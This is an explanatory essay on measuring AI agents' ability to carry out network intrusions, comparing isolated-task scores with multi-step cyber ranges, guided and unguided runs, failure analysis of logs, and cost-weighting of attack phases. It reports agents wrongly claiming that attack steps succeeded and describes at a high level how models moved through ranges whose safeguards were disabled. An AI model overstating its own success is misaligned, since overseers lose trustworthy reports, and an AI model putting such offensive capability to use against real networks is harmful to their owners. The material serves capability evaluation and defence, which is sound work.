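Irregular's Atomic Challenges are isolated tasks in three areas: network attack simulation (which includes network mapping, firewalls and file servers), vulnerability research and exploitation (which includes reverse engineering, cryptography and writing exploits), and evasion. CyScenarioBench, which also tests planning and recovery, has ten or so multi-stage scenarios. In September 2026 Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's previous model on both suites, and also on FrontierCyber, its set of attacks on real products:

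| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on two of the three kinds of isolated task and still failed nearly three-quarters of its attempts at the scenarios.

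Multiplying the three isolated scores, as if every scenario needed one task of each kind, gives a predicted success rate of 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's actual rate is lower than predicted, and GPT-6 Astra's is higher. Since GPT-6 Astra completes scenarios more often than isolated evasion tasks, the scenarios must on average require easier evasion, or none.

If evasion is left out of the calculation, GPT-6 Astra's predicted success rate is 100%, yet the model failed 41% of the time. The scenarios may require something that the isolated tasks don't test. Irregular's earlier assessment of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supports this, because that model did worse when a task required quick decisions or consistent reasoning over a long period. But an agent with a small failure rate can also get a perfect score on a few tasks. An agent that completes 98% of steps has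 a 67% chance of a perfect score in 20 tries, but it would finish a 26-step operation only 59% of the time if every step had to succeed.

A test stops distinguishing between models when their scores approach 100%. GPT-5.5 had already averaged 100% on the network tasks, so no later model could score higher. The CyScenarioBench average was still low enough to more than double between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

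The earlier assessment also gives some idea of how much a single model's scores can vary. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98%, 91% and 56% on the isolated tasks, four to six points higher than in September, and 28% on CyScenarioBench. The number of scenarios fell from 11 to ten between the two assessments, and the isolated tasks or the setup may also have changed. Whatever caused the variation, the one-point difference between the two models on evasion is too small to show which is better at it.

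If both assessments used the same 22 medium and hard Atomic Challenges, counting tasks solved at least once would rank the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 in the earlier assessment. GPT-6 Astra solved 20, and the two it never solved must be evasion tasks because it averaged 100% in the other two areas. This count doesn't measure how often a model fails, which matters a great deal in a long operation. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the 11 scenarios at least once but failed 72% of the time.

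FrontierCyber is more realistic than the Atomic Challenges, but it doesn't test complete intrusions either. Each challenge sets one objective on one product. In one, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser and ran its own code. However, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape.

Its results also show how hard it is to predict difficulty. Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) before the models attempt them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. If specialists can't reliably tell a Medium challenge from a Hard one, we can't assume that an isolated task is about as difficult as the corresponding step of a scenario.

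### AISI's tasks and The Last Ones

AISI's isolated tasks have four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

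The easier tasks gave little sign that this model would be the first. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, and that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored in a similar range. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

A model's average number of completed steps should not be mistaken for its success rate. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, but finished only three of its ten runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed in total, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. The same average could have come from ten runs that all stopped at step 22, or from six complete runs and four that stopped at step 7. Evaluators should publish the number of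 complete runs beside the average, and preferably the step at which each run ended.

The Decoder reports a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. In ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice, Mythos Preview three times and GPT-5.4 never. GPT-5.4 is well behind on both the isolated tasks and the range, but neither shows which of the other two models is better. GPT-5.4's last place on both isn't very strong evidence that the tasks predict the range, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything and almost any two tests would put it last.

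AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good checkpoints would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

The newer checkpoint's results on a second range make it more likely that the improvement is real. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The early checkpoint never finished it, and the newer one did so in three of ten attempts. AISI warned against concluding from the early failure that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. It got stuck there even though it could solve most expert puzzles. A low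 score on a whole range can therefore be misleading about a model's skill at one part of it, even the part the range is named for.

The length of the attack doesn't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of score. AISI has six isolated tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed a limit on its budget. But in AISI's updated results, GPT-5.5 finished the 20-hour range in only three of ten attempts. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with that success rate on the range should complete only about half to three-fifths of tasks that take eight to 12 hours. AISI has timed few people on the six tasks, so their lengths are rough, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the range requires more than the ability to work for a long time. An obvious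 candidate is the ability to keep track of many machines and decide what to do next.

### Differences in difficulty, budget and feedback

The expert tasks are difficult even for specialists, whereas The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route that AISI planted. A model could fail a quarter of the expert tasks and still have every skill that the range requires, so subtracting a range score from an isolated score doesn't measure the difficulty of joining the steps together.

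Token limits also differ. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers allowed up to 50 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, for each isolated task and 100 million for the whole of The Last Ones. The limit for the full range averages about three million tokens for each of its 32 steps. An agent might therefore solve a problem in isolation by using more tokens than would be available for it during the range.

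All ten models that attempted the isolated tasks were still improving when they reached those limits, as were three of the five that attempted The Last Ones. These models may have failed only because they ran out of tokens. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview didn't finish every run on the range either, but its progress had levelled off before the limit, so more tokens would probably have helped it little.

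The agent also gets more useful feedback on an isolated task. AISI's software reports only whether the agent has completed its task, not how far it has got. An agent working on an isolated task therefore learns whether that one piece of work succeeded and can try again if it didn't. On the range, it learns only whether it has reached the final objective, so it has to judge for itself whether it has found everything useful on the equivalent of the dealer server.

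Even two isolated scores for the same model may not be comparable. AISI's published results come from different selections of its tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used 71 tasks, and AISI's comparison of open models used 70, according to The Decoder. When tracking progress over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, though it knows this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task would have to be before they started to fail.

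### Zero Energy

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had scored only six percentage points apart on Irregular's network tasks.

The older model may have been closer than that. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting. And a perfect record in 12 runs doesn't mean a model always succeeds, because one that succeeds 78% of the time would have a perfect record in about one of every 20 sets of 12 runs.

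A range can also become too easy for success rates to separate models. The two Astra models have the same success rate on Zero Energy, but evaluators can still compare their time and cost. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which news reports featured, took just over five hours and cost about $50.

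AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an advantage that AISI hadn't planned. They started outside the protected part of the network, and AISI expected them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. Instead, they could disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly. They still had no passwords, but in effect they had a foothold from the start.

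Despite AISI's intentions, Zero Energy mainly tests what happens after the break-in, as The Last Ones does. The next version will have separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold inside it. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work properly on the simulated machines. The software lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

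AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have helped the models do more. That is reasonable for this network under these conditions, but the results don't set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against a company with a working security team.

The models treated the range's defences as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. This would have been hard to predict from most isolated tasks, and AISI had not seen it on its earlier ranges. But scores on CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, which often requires an agent to find an unknown flaw, did show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Both were better guides to performance on Zero Energy than the Atomic Challenges were, though this is only one pair of models.

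Even so, success on one complete test doesn't guarantee success on another. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run but failed 41% of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios. Irregular's scenarios may be harder in some respects, or Irregular may have allowed the model less time. An evaluator checking whether part scores predict success on complete intrusions therefore has to specify which complete test the scores are being compared with.

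### When failure on a part is evidence of inability

Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts when CAISI ran it on the range. Yet NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, reports that the model didn't get its own code to run on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. The ExploitBench result alone could therefore lead someone to underestimate what Kimi K3 can break into.

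One complete run is enough to show that an agent can carry out the intrusion, because it is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck. The two results are consistent because ExploitBench requires an agent to defeat the protections of a modern browser component, and an intruder can evidently complete The Last Ones without being able to do that. Kimi K3's score of zero is more relevant to well-defended targets, where there may be no easier way in.

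GPT-6 Astra's evasion score could have misled people in the same way. The model failed almost half of its attempts at Irregular's evasion tasks, yet it solved Zero Energy with automatic protection running on the machines. That protection may have been easier to avoid than the tools in Irregular's tasks, or the model may have found a route where the protection made little difference. If people had been investigating alarms, the model's weakness at evasion might well have stopped it.

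An agent's failure on one part is good evidence that it can't complete the whole intrusion only if every route to the goal needs that part, the test version is no harder than the real one, and the agent had enough tokens and time. Hard tests don't easily meet these conditions. Someone may already have published an exploit for the flaw in the furniture company's dealer server, so an agent could fail every expert task and still take over the server. Failure on an easy task is more informative. If an agent can't log in to a second machine when given a working password and clear instructions, it probably won't get from the dealer server to the payroll records.

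### When success on a part is evidence of ability

An evaluator who relied on success in isolated tasks would have overestimated how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 carry out complete intrusions. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. It scored 94% and 85% on two kinds of isolated task and solved every medium and hard Atomic Challenge at least once, but it completed 27% of scenario attempts and never solved Zero Energy. GPT-5.5 had a perfect average on Irregular's network tasks but finished The Last Ones in at most three of ten attempts.

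Those successes still rule out some explanations for a failed run. If GPT-5.6 Sol can map a network in an isolated task almost every time, it probably didn't fail on Zero Energy because it lacks the general ability to map networks. It may have met a harder version of the problem, or mapped the network correctly and then pursued the wrong machine.

To narrow this down, evaluators could restart the range at the step where a model usually stops, as they could on RangeBench, but with everything the model had found by then and only its remaining budget. This removes the differences in difficulty and budget that make the published comparisons hard to interpret. If a model reliably completes the step after a restart but seldom gets past it in full runs, it must be losing track of something along the way, such as its plan or a password it found hours earlier.

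## Separating planning from execution with guided and unguided runs

An agent may fail a step because it can't carry it out or because it never thinks to try it. Evaluators can separate these causes by running the agent on the same network several times and changing only what they tell it. The agent receives only the goal in an unguided run, while in a guided run the evaluator also supplies intermediate steps or hints.

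In the furniture company example, the agent's goal is to copy out the financial records. A hint might be that the dealer server holds something useful. A full set of ordered steps would tell the agent to take control of the dealer server, find a password there, log in to the second machine, and continue until it reaches the finance system. An agent that succeeds only with the ordered steps has trouble mainly with finding the plan, but if it fails even when given the steps, the main problem is probably carrying them out.

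### What the difference in scores means

Suppose an agent finds a workable plan with probability p and carries out a workable plan with probability e. Its guided success rate is e, and its unguided rate is p × e.

Suppose two agents each find a workable plan half the time. The first can carry it out 80% of the time, so it scores 40% unguided and 80% guided. The second can carry it out only 10% of the time, so it scores 5% unguided and 10% guided. The agents are equally good at planning, but the difference between the guided and unguided scores is 40 percentage points for the first and five for the second. Dividing the unguided score by the guided score gives 0.5 for both, which is the correct value of p. Evaluators should therefore publish both scores as well as the difference.

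Comparing success rates between guided and unguided runs also requires enough runs of each. If an agent succeeds about half the time, 20 runs in each condition leave the difference uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, while 100 runs in each reduce that to about 14.

### What else guidance changes

The calculation assumes that guidance supplies only a plan, but hints usually reveal facts too. For example, *RangeFactory* reports that Kimi-K3's completion rate on RangeBench rose from 15.4% to 55.7% when the agent received a map, the flaws and the passwords, but no ordered steps.

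Evaluators can separate the two effects by supplying facts and steps independently. These results are invented:

| | No extra facts | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal only** | 10% | 40% |
| **Ordered steps** | 20% | 60% |

The ordered steps add 10 percentage points without the facts and 20 points with them. An evaluator who compared only the 10% with the 60% would wrongly attribute the whole 50-point difference to the difficulty of finding the plan. Steps and facts can never be separated perfectly, because telling an agent to look for a password on the dealer server reveals that there is one.

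Guidance can also force the agent onto a poor route. An agent that is good at tricking employees might do worse if its instructions send it through the dealer server. To avoid this, testers can let the agent depart from the steps and count success by any route, or they can give it the plan from one of its own successful runs. If it often fails with a plan it has already completed once, its execution is unreliable.

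Finally, a guided agent may get more time, or learn from each new instruction that the previous step is over. Guided and unguided runs should have the same total budget and the same feedback on progress.

### Cybench and AutoPenBench

Cybench was an early use of this method. Stanford CRFM's researchers divided each of its 40 competition challenges into smaller questions. In one challenge, the guided agent first had to say which file contained the account details, then which file contained a flaw in the login check, and so on until the last question asked for the flag. In 2024 they ran eight models once on every challenge in each mode:

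| Model | Solved unguided | Solved guided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **31** | **35** |

Four models did better with guidance, three did worse and one did the same. Most of these changes were a single challenge, so luck could explain them. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each challenge in four different setups. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight comparisons and never lowered it. In the best case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 challenges with guidance, up from eight without it. The hardest challenge it solved with guidance had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, compared with 11 minutes for the hardest it solved without.

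An unguided agent could take 15 actions in total, while a guided agent could take five per question, which came to 25 in the login challenge. The questions also gave away facts. In the login challenge, the third question names the file that is the answer to the second. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and still found the flag.

On the hardest challenge, the guiding questions pointed to the right kind of attack, but no model could make it work because that required several further insights into cryptography. An agent can therefore fail a guided run because it lacks an insight, not just because it typed the wrong commands.

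Cybench can no longer measure how much having to plan lowers the best models' scores. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic ran, each on the first attempt, so guidance could not have raised its score.

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, found a much larger gap. They gave GPT-4o 33 tasks, which it attempted alone and then with a person who supplied one subtask at a time:

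| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 22 simple exercises | 6 | 13 |
| 11 known flaws in real software | 1 | 8 |
| **All 33** | **7 (21%)** | **21 (64%)** |

Dividing 7 by 21 doesn't show that GPT-4o found a workable plan only a third of the time, because the person did more than supply a plan. They read the agent's report after each subtask, used it to choose the next one, and could tell the agent that it had made a mistake. The software also cleared the agent's memory between subtasks, leaving only the report, and Gioacchini and colleagues think this helped it to concentrate.

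The result is good evidence of what GPT-4o could do with a knowledgeable partner, which matters if human attackers use AI as an assistant. To isolate the effect of planning, the person would have to write the subtasks in advance, and the unguided agent's memory would have to be cleared as regularly as the guided agent's.

### Incalmo: supplying the execution instead

Incalmo, a system built by Singer and colleagues, leaves most of the planning to the model and takes over most of the execution. The model chooses among five high-level actions: scanning a network, moving to another machine, raising privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. Ordinary software translates each choice into commands. If the model chooses to move to a particular server, for example, the software looks for a known flaw there and runs a matching exploit from a library. The model can also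 query a database of what it has found so far and an attack graph of possible routes.

Incalmo had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each of MHBench's 40 networks. A network counted as a success if the system obtained at least one critical machine or data store in any trial. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks with Claude Sonnet 4 doing the planning. A conventional agent that used the same model and wrote its own commands succeeded on three.

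The success rule is generous, however. Incalmo obtained every critical asset on only nine networks, even with its five trials combined. Sometimes the model took one asset and stopped, or didn't query the attack graph for other routes. The three networks where it failed required scans from both inside and outside, and the model didn't seem to account for the possibility that the results could differ. These are planning failures, which are easier to see once software handles the commands.

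Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system. They ran most of these tests on ten networks with various planning models, but tried AI execution on only three networks:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete Incalmo | Succeeded on 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| The model can't query the database or attack graph | Succeeded on 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| 19 small actions replace the five high-level ones | No success with any of 10 models |
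| AI agents carry out all five high-level actions | No success on any of 3 networks |

In the third row, the models had 19 ready-made small actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular program, so badly written commands can't be the main reason they failed. The models could not combine the small actions into a complete attack. Incalmo's high-level actions therefore included some of the planning as well as the execution. Whether a decision counts as planning or execution depends on how large the steps are, so evaluators should publish the list of actions along with the score.

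In the last row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out the actions, with at most ten exchanges for each. When it handled only lateral movement and software did the rest, the system succeeded on all three networks. Small weaknesses in several actions may have compounded when the model had to do everything.

Anthropic notes that some of Incalmo's tools were built for these scenarios, so its results may not carry over to other networks. Newer models also need Incalmo less. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the simulation of the Equifax breach in some trials with only a command line, which Sonnet 3.5 could not do. Evaluators have to repeat this kind of comparison for each new model, because the results apply only to the model tested.

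### Reading the logs of failed runs

Evaluators can also read the log of a failed run to find out why it failed. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* sorts 200 failed runs by cause in this way. In 42%, the agent lacked a tool or knowledge it needed, or described the right approach but got the command wrong. In the other 58%, it had shown that it could use its tools but planned badly or lost track of what it had found. These planning and memory problems accounted for 79% of failures on a Windows network that required five to ten steps, but only about a third on web tasks that required one to three.

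The researchers checked these labels by giving one system better documentation for its tools. Its success rate on the 104 web tasks rose from 27% to 38%, so about 15% of its failures became successes. The researchers thought better tools would fix far more, 68% of the failures on those tasks across five systems. Documentation alone may not have been enough, or the agents may have got past one obstacle and then met another. Evaluators can find the first problem in a log, but they have to remove it and run the task again to learn whether it was the only one.

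### The Canadian study

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) combined different levels of guidance with a close reading of the logs. The National Research Council of Canada carried out the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The agent tested uses the same model as a planner and as a validator, which decides whether each step worked. A program runs the commands.

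The study used two lateral-movement scenarios in a simulated Windows network without active defenders. In scenario 1, the agent starts with an ordinary account on a workstation where an administrator is logged in, and must obtain other credentials and reach a protected resource. In scenario 2, it starts with administrator rights on a server that gives access to other machines. It must go through another workstation to reach a restricted file and then remove its traces.

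Each scenario had three modes:

- **Expert-defined:** an expert who had solved the scenario by hand supplied nine or ten ordered subtasks, with a way to check each.
- **Self-scaffolded:** the model received a high-level objective and wrote its own subtasks and checks.
- **Fully autonomous:** the model received the objective and whatever it could observe from its starting point, and chose its next aims as it went.

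Five AI judges then read each complete log, and each named one main obstacle. Their options included:

- **Planning:** the strategy was wrong, incomplete or based on unchecked assumptions.
- **Execution:** the strategy could have worked, but the agent got the commands or tools wrong.
- **State tracking:** the agent was wrong about what it had achieved or obtained.
- **Recovery:** the agent had useful evidence of a failure but didn't change its approach.
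- **Validation or framework:** the validator or the surrounding software got in the way.

The table shows which obstacle received the most votes for each of four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Mode | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-defined | Execution: 3 models; execution and planning tied: 1 | Planning: 2; recovery: 1; planning and recovery tied: 1 |
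| Self-scaffolded | Planning: 4 | Execution: 3; execution and planning tied: 1 |
| Fully autonomous | Planning: 2; recovery: 1; planning and framework tied: 1 | Planning: 3; incomplete: 1 |

The first two rows for scenario 1 match expectations. When an expert supplied the steps, the models mostly struggled to carry them out, and when they had to write their own, they struggled with planning. Scenario 2 shows almost the opposite. Even with the expert's subtasks, the models relied on passwords and permissions they had not checked, and none reached the last three subtasks. When they wrote their own subtasks, the usual obstacle was installing a remote-control program. For example, some commands still contained placeholders, and some agents assumed that a program had connected because it had started.

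An expert's list of subtasks leaves the agent to work out how to do each one, so each still requires some planning. The guided and unguided runs may also have stopped at different points, in which case the judges were looking at different problems. One scenario is not enough to establish whether a model's weakness is planning or execution.

State tracking never received the most votes, but this is weak evidence that the models tracked state well. An agent's mistaken belief that a password works could fall under either planning or state tracking, and each judge had to choose one. At least four of the five judges agreed on only 12 of the 23 runs in the table, and no human checked their labels. The table omits one run because a provider's safety filter blocked the request and a judge could not assess it.

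Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run for each model, scenario and mode, so the study does not estimate failure rates. Suppose a model fails nine times because of badly written commands, then gets much further on the tenth attempt before choosing a wrong route. The study would include only the tenth run, which the judges would probably label a planning problem. Successful runs can also receive a label. In scenario 1, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the objective with its own subtasks, but the judges still named planning as its main obstacle.

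For the expert-defined runs, the researchers also measured which subtasks took each model unusually many resources. For each subtask, they counted how many standard deviations the model's tokens, attempts and time were above the average across models, then added the three numbers, counting below-average values as zero. A model two standard deviations above average in tokens, one above in attempts and below average in time would score 3. High scores were most common on tasks involving credentials and lateral movement. However, a subtask that takes every model the same large amount of resources scores zero, so this method misses difficulties that all the models share.

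### Recognising failure and revising the plan

An agent may notice a failure and still have no better idea of what to do. In scenario 1, some agents assumed one account's password would work for another, then kept trying it with different tools. Lohrasbi and colleagues count this as repetition. To count as adapting, an agent has to change the assumption, gather evidence that tests it, or switch to a substantially different strategy. Claude Opus 4.5 adapted in its successful run when it gave up on extracting passwords from the machine and tried common passwords on many accounts instead.

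The judges often reported no meaningful adaptation. In scenario 1, they did so in 5 of 20 verdicts with the expert's subtasks, 15 of 20 with the model's own and 20 of 20 under full autonomy. In scenario 2, the figures were 20 of 20, 20 of 20 and 12 of 15. Each set of 20 verdicts covers only four runs, too few to conclude that autonomy generally makes agents less adaptable.

*From Assistant to Agent* provides better evidence that recognising failure and revising a plan are separate abilities. Its researchers checked 360 runs by hand, in which three systems tried to exploit 20 known flaws. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. Each system ran with an older model, GPT-4.1, and a newer one, GPT-5.1. The table shows how many of the failed runs contained each problem:

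| System | Wrongly judged that something had worked: older → newer model | Repeated a mistake within the run: older → newer model |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 32.1% → 6.7% | 51.8% → 82.2% |
| PentestAgent | 48.1% → 41.5% | 75.9% → 39.0% |
| EnIGMA | 80.9% → 89.6% | 85.1% → 64.6% |

With the newer model, PentestGPT became much better at recognising failure but repeated its mistakes more often. EnIGMA became worse at recognising failure but repeated its mistakes less often. The percentages cover only failed runs, and PentestGPT failed less often with the newer model. But its increase in repeated mistakes isn't just an effect of the smaller total, because the number of runs with repeated mistakes also rose, from 29 to 37.

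An evaluator can test the two abilities separately by stopping a run just after a failed step. The evaluator first asks each agent whether the step worked, which tests recognition. The evaluator then tells every agent that the step failed, including those that already knew, and watches whether they revise their plans. If the maintenance password doesn't work, looking for another account counts as a revised plan, but trying the same password through a different program does not.

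### Diagnosing a failed run

Categories of failure should be specific enough to suggest a follow-up test. *MazeRunner* (2026) separates planning errors from forgotten clues, good routes abandoned too early, and exploit code that doesn't work. The table below adds the two abilities from the previous section. Many failed runs have more than one cause, so evaluators should change one thing at a time and repeat each test. They should also repeat the run unchanged from the same point, to allow for luck.

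| What the log shows | Likely problem | What to change in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the facts it needs but pursues the wrong machine or flaw | Planning | Supply the ordered steps without new facts |
| It chooses the right action but the commands or code don't work | Execution | Supply a working tool for that action |
| It found a password earlier but searches for it again or never uses it | State tracking | Put the password back in its notes |
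| It leaves a promising route before testing it properly | Giving up too early | Tell it that the route can work, with the same budget |
| It reports success although the check fails | Recognising failure | Tell it that the step failed |
| It knows that the step failed but repeats the same idea | Revising the plan | Tell it which assumption was wrong |

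## Weighting phases by what they cost attackers

After scoring an agent on every phase, an evaluator still has to decide how much each score matters. A simple average weights the phases equally, but some take attackers far more time and skill than others. An agent that automates an afternoon's work adds little to what attackers can already do, while one that automates several weeks of a specialist's work may allow more people to attack and existing attackers to attack more often.

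### Calculating with cost shares

Suppose the intrusion at the furniture company costs an attacker 100 units. The first column of numbers below divides that cost among the phases, using invented shares. The other two columns show the cost after AI reduces some of the phases to a tenth of their original cost.

| Phase | Without AI | Preparation ten times cheaper | All but movement ten times cheaper |
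|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the company | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Preparing a way in | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Getting in and keeping access | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Moving through the network to the records | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Copying the records out | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **73** | **41.5** |

Cutting a 10-unit phase to a tenth of its cost lowers the total from 100 units to 91, while the same cut to the 35-unit phase lowers it to 68.5. With equal weights, each phase would cost 20 units, and cutting any one of them to a tenth would leave 82.

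In the last column, movement through the network, the one phase that AI didn't make cheaper, accounts for 84% of the remaining cost. Even if the other four phases became free, the attacker would still pay 35, about a third of the original cost. Further progress on those four phases could cut the remaining cost by at most 16%, so the evaluator should focus the next tests on movement through the network.

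A lower cost can make a company worth attacking, but only if it falls below what the attacker expects to gain. If a unit is $100, a 100-unit intrusion costs $10,000, and an attacker who expects to gain $6,000 on average would leave the company alone. At 73 units the attacker would still lose $1,300 on average, but at 41.5 units the attacker would make $1,850.

How much AI increases the number of attacks depends on who does the work. A lone attacker who spends 100 hours on each intrusion could carry out 2.4 times as many if AI cut that to 41.5 hours. A gang whose only network specialist is already fully booked could not carry out any more, because AI has not saved that person any time. Movement through the network is the gang's bottleneck phase, the one whose cost or difficulty limits how many intrusions it can complete.

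A cheap but unreliable agent can raise the attacker's costs. Suppose an agent copies out the records for a tenth of the price but fails half the time, and a failure ends the intrusion. Each attempt costs 91 units and the attacker needs two attempts on average, so a successful intrusion costs 182. Failure in an early phase wastes less, because the attacker has not yet paid for the later phases.

### Google DeepMind's framework

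Rodriguez and colleagues based their 2025 framework on this kind of reasoning, arguing that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on experts. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, evaluators could track the price of a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks.

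To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
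- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers

They then looked for bottlenecks in two ways. The first used detailed reconstructions of real attacks from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. This produced a list of obstacles for each type of attack, but not what each one costs the attacker. For a zero-day attack, for example, the attacker has to find the flaw, write a reliable exploit, use it before anyone fixes the flaw, and keep the flaw secret.

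The second was a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google, who estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two attacks. For every phase, they estimated the direct expenses and the number of days that a Google specialist of median skill would need without AI tools. A second expert reviewed or separately estimated each attack. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

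| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks. If the dollar figures are also averages over all 13, actions on objectives accounted for 63% of the total cost, although its average share was under 18%. The difference comes from SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign in which the attackers hid malicious code in a software update. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The average share is the better guide to a typical attack in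 this group because it counts every attack equally, whereas weights based on total dollars would mostly reflect SolarWinds.

Even so, these weights come from cases the researchers picked because they caused, or could have caused, mass deaths, great economic damage or state-level espionage. They found that costs were spread more evenly across phases in the big data breaches than in the other attacks, so the furniture company's intruder may also face more evenly spread costs than the table suggests. The 10% rule would label all five phases in the furniture company example as bottlenecks, including the two that cost only 10 units each, so ranking the phases by cost is more useful than sorting them into bottlenecks and the rest.

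For the tests, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 unpublished challenges from a testing firm, Pattern Labs, and matched them to the bottlenecks. The framework's last stage was to combine the results into a "cost differential score", which would be higher for a model that could do more to disrupt the economics of attacks.

### The missing cost score

Rodriguez and colleagues never gave this score a value or a formula. They proposed measuring success rates and savings in time and expertise, but reported only success rates. Their heatmap of potential cost reductions by phase and type of attack has no numbers and leaves out cross-site scripting.

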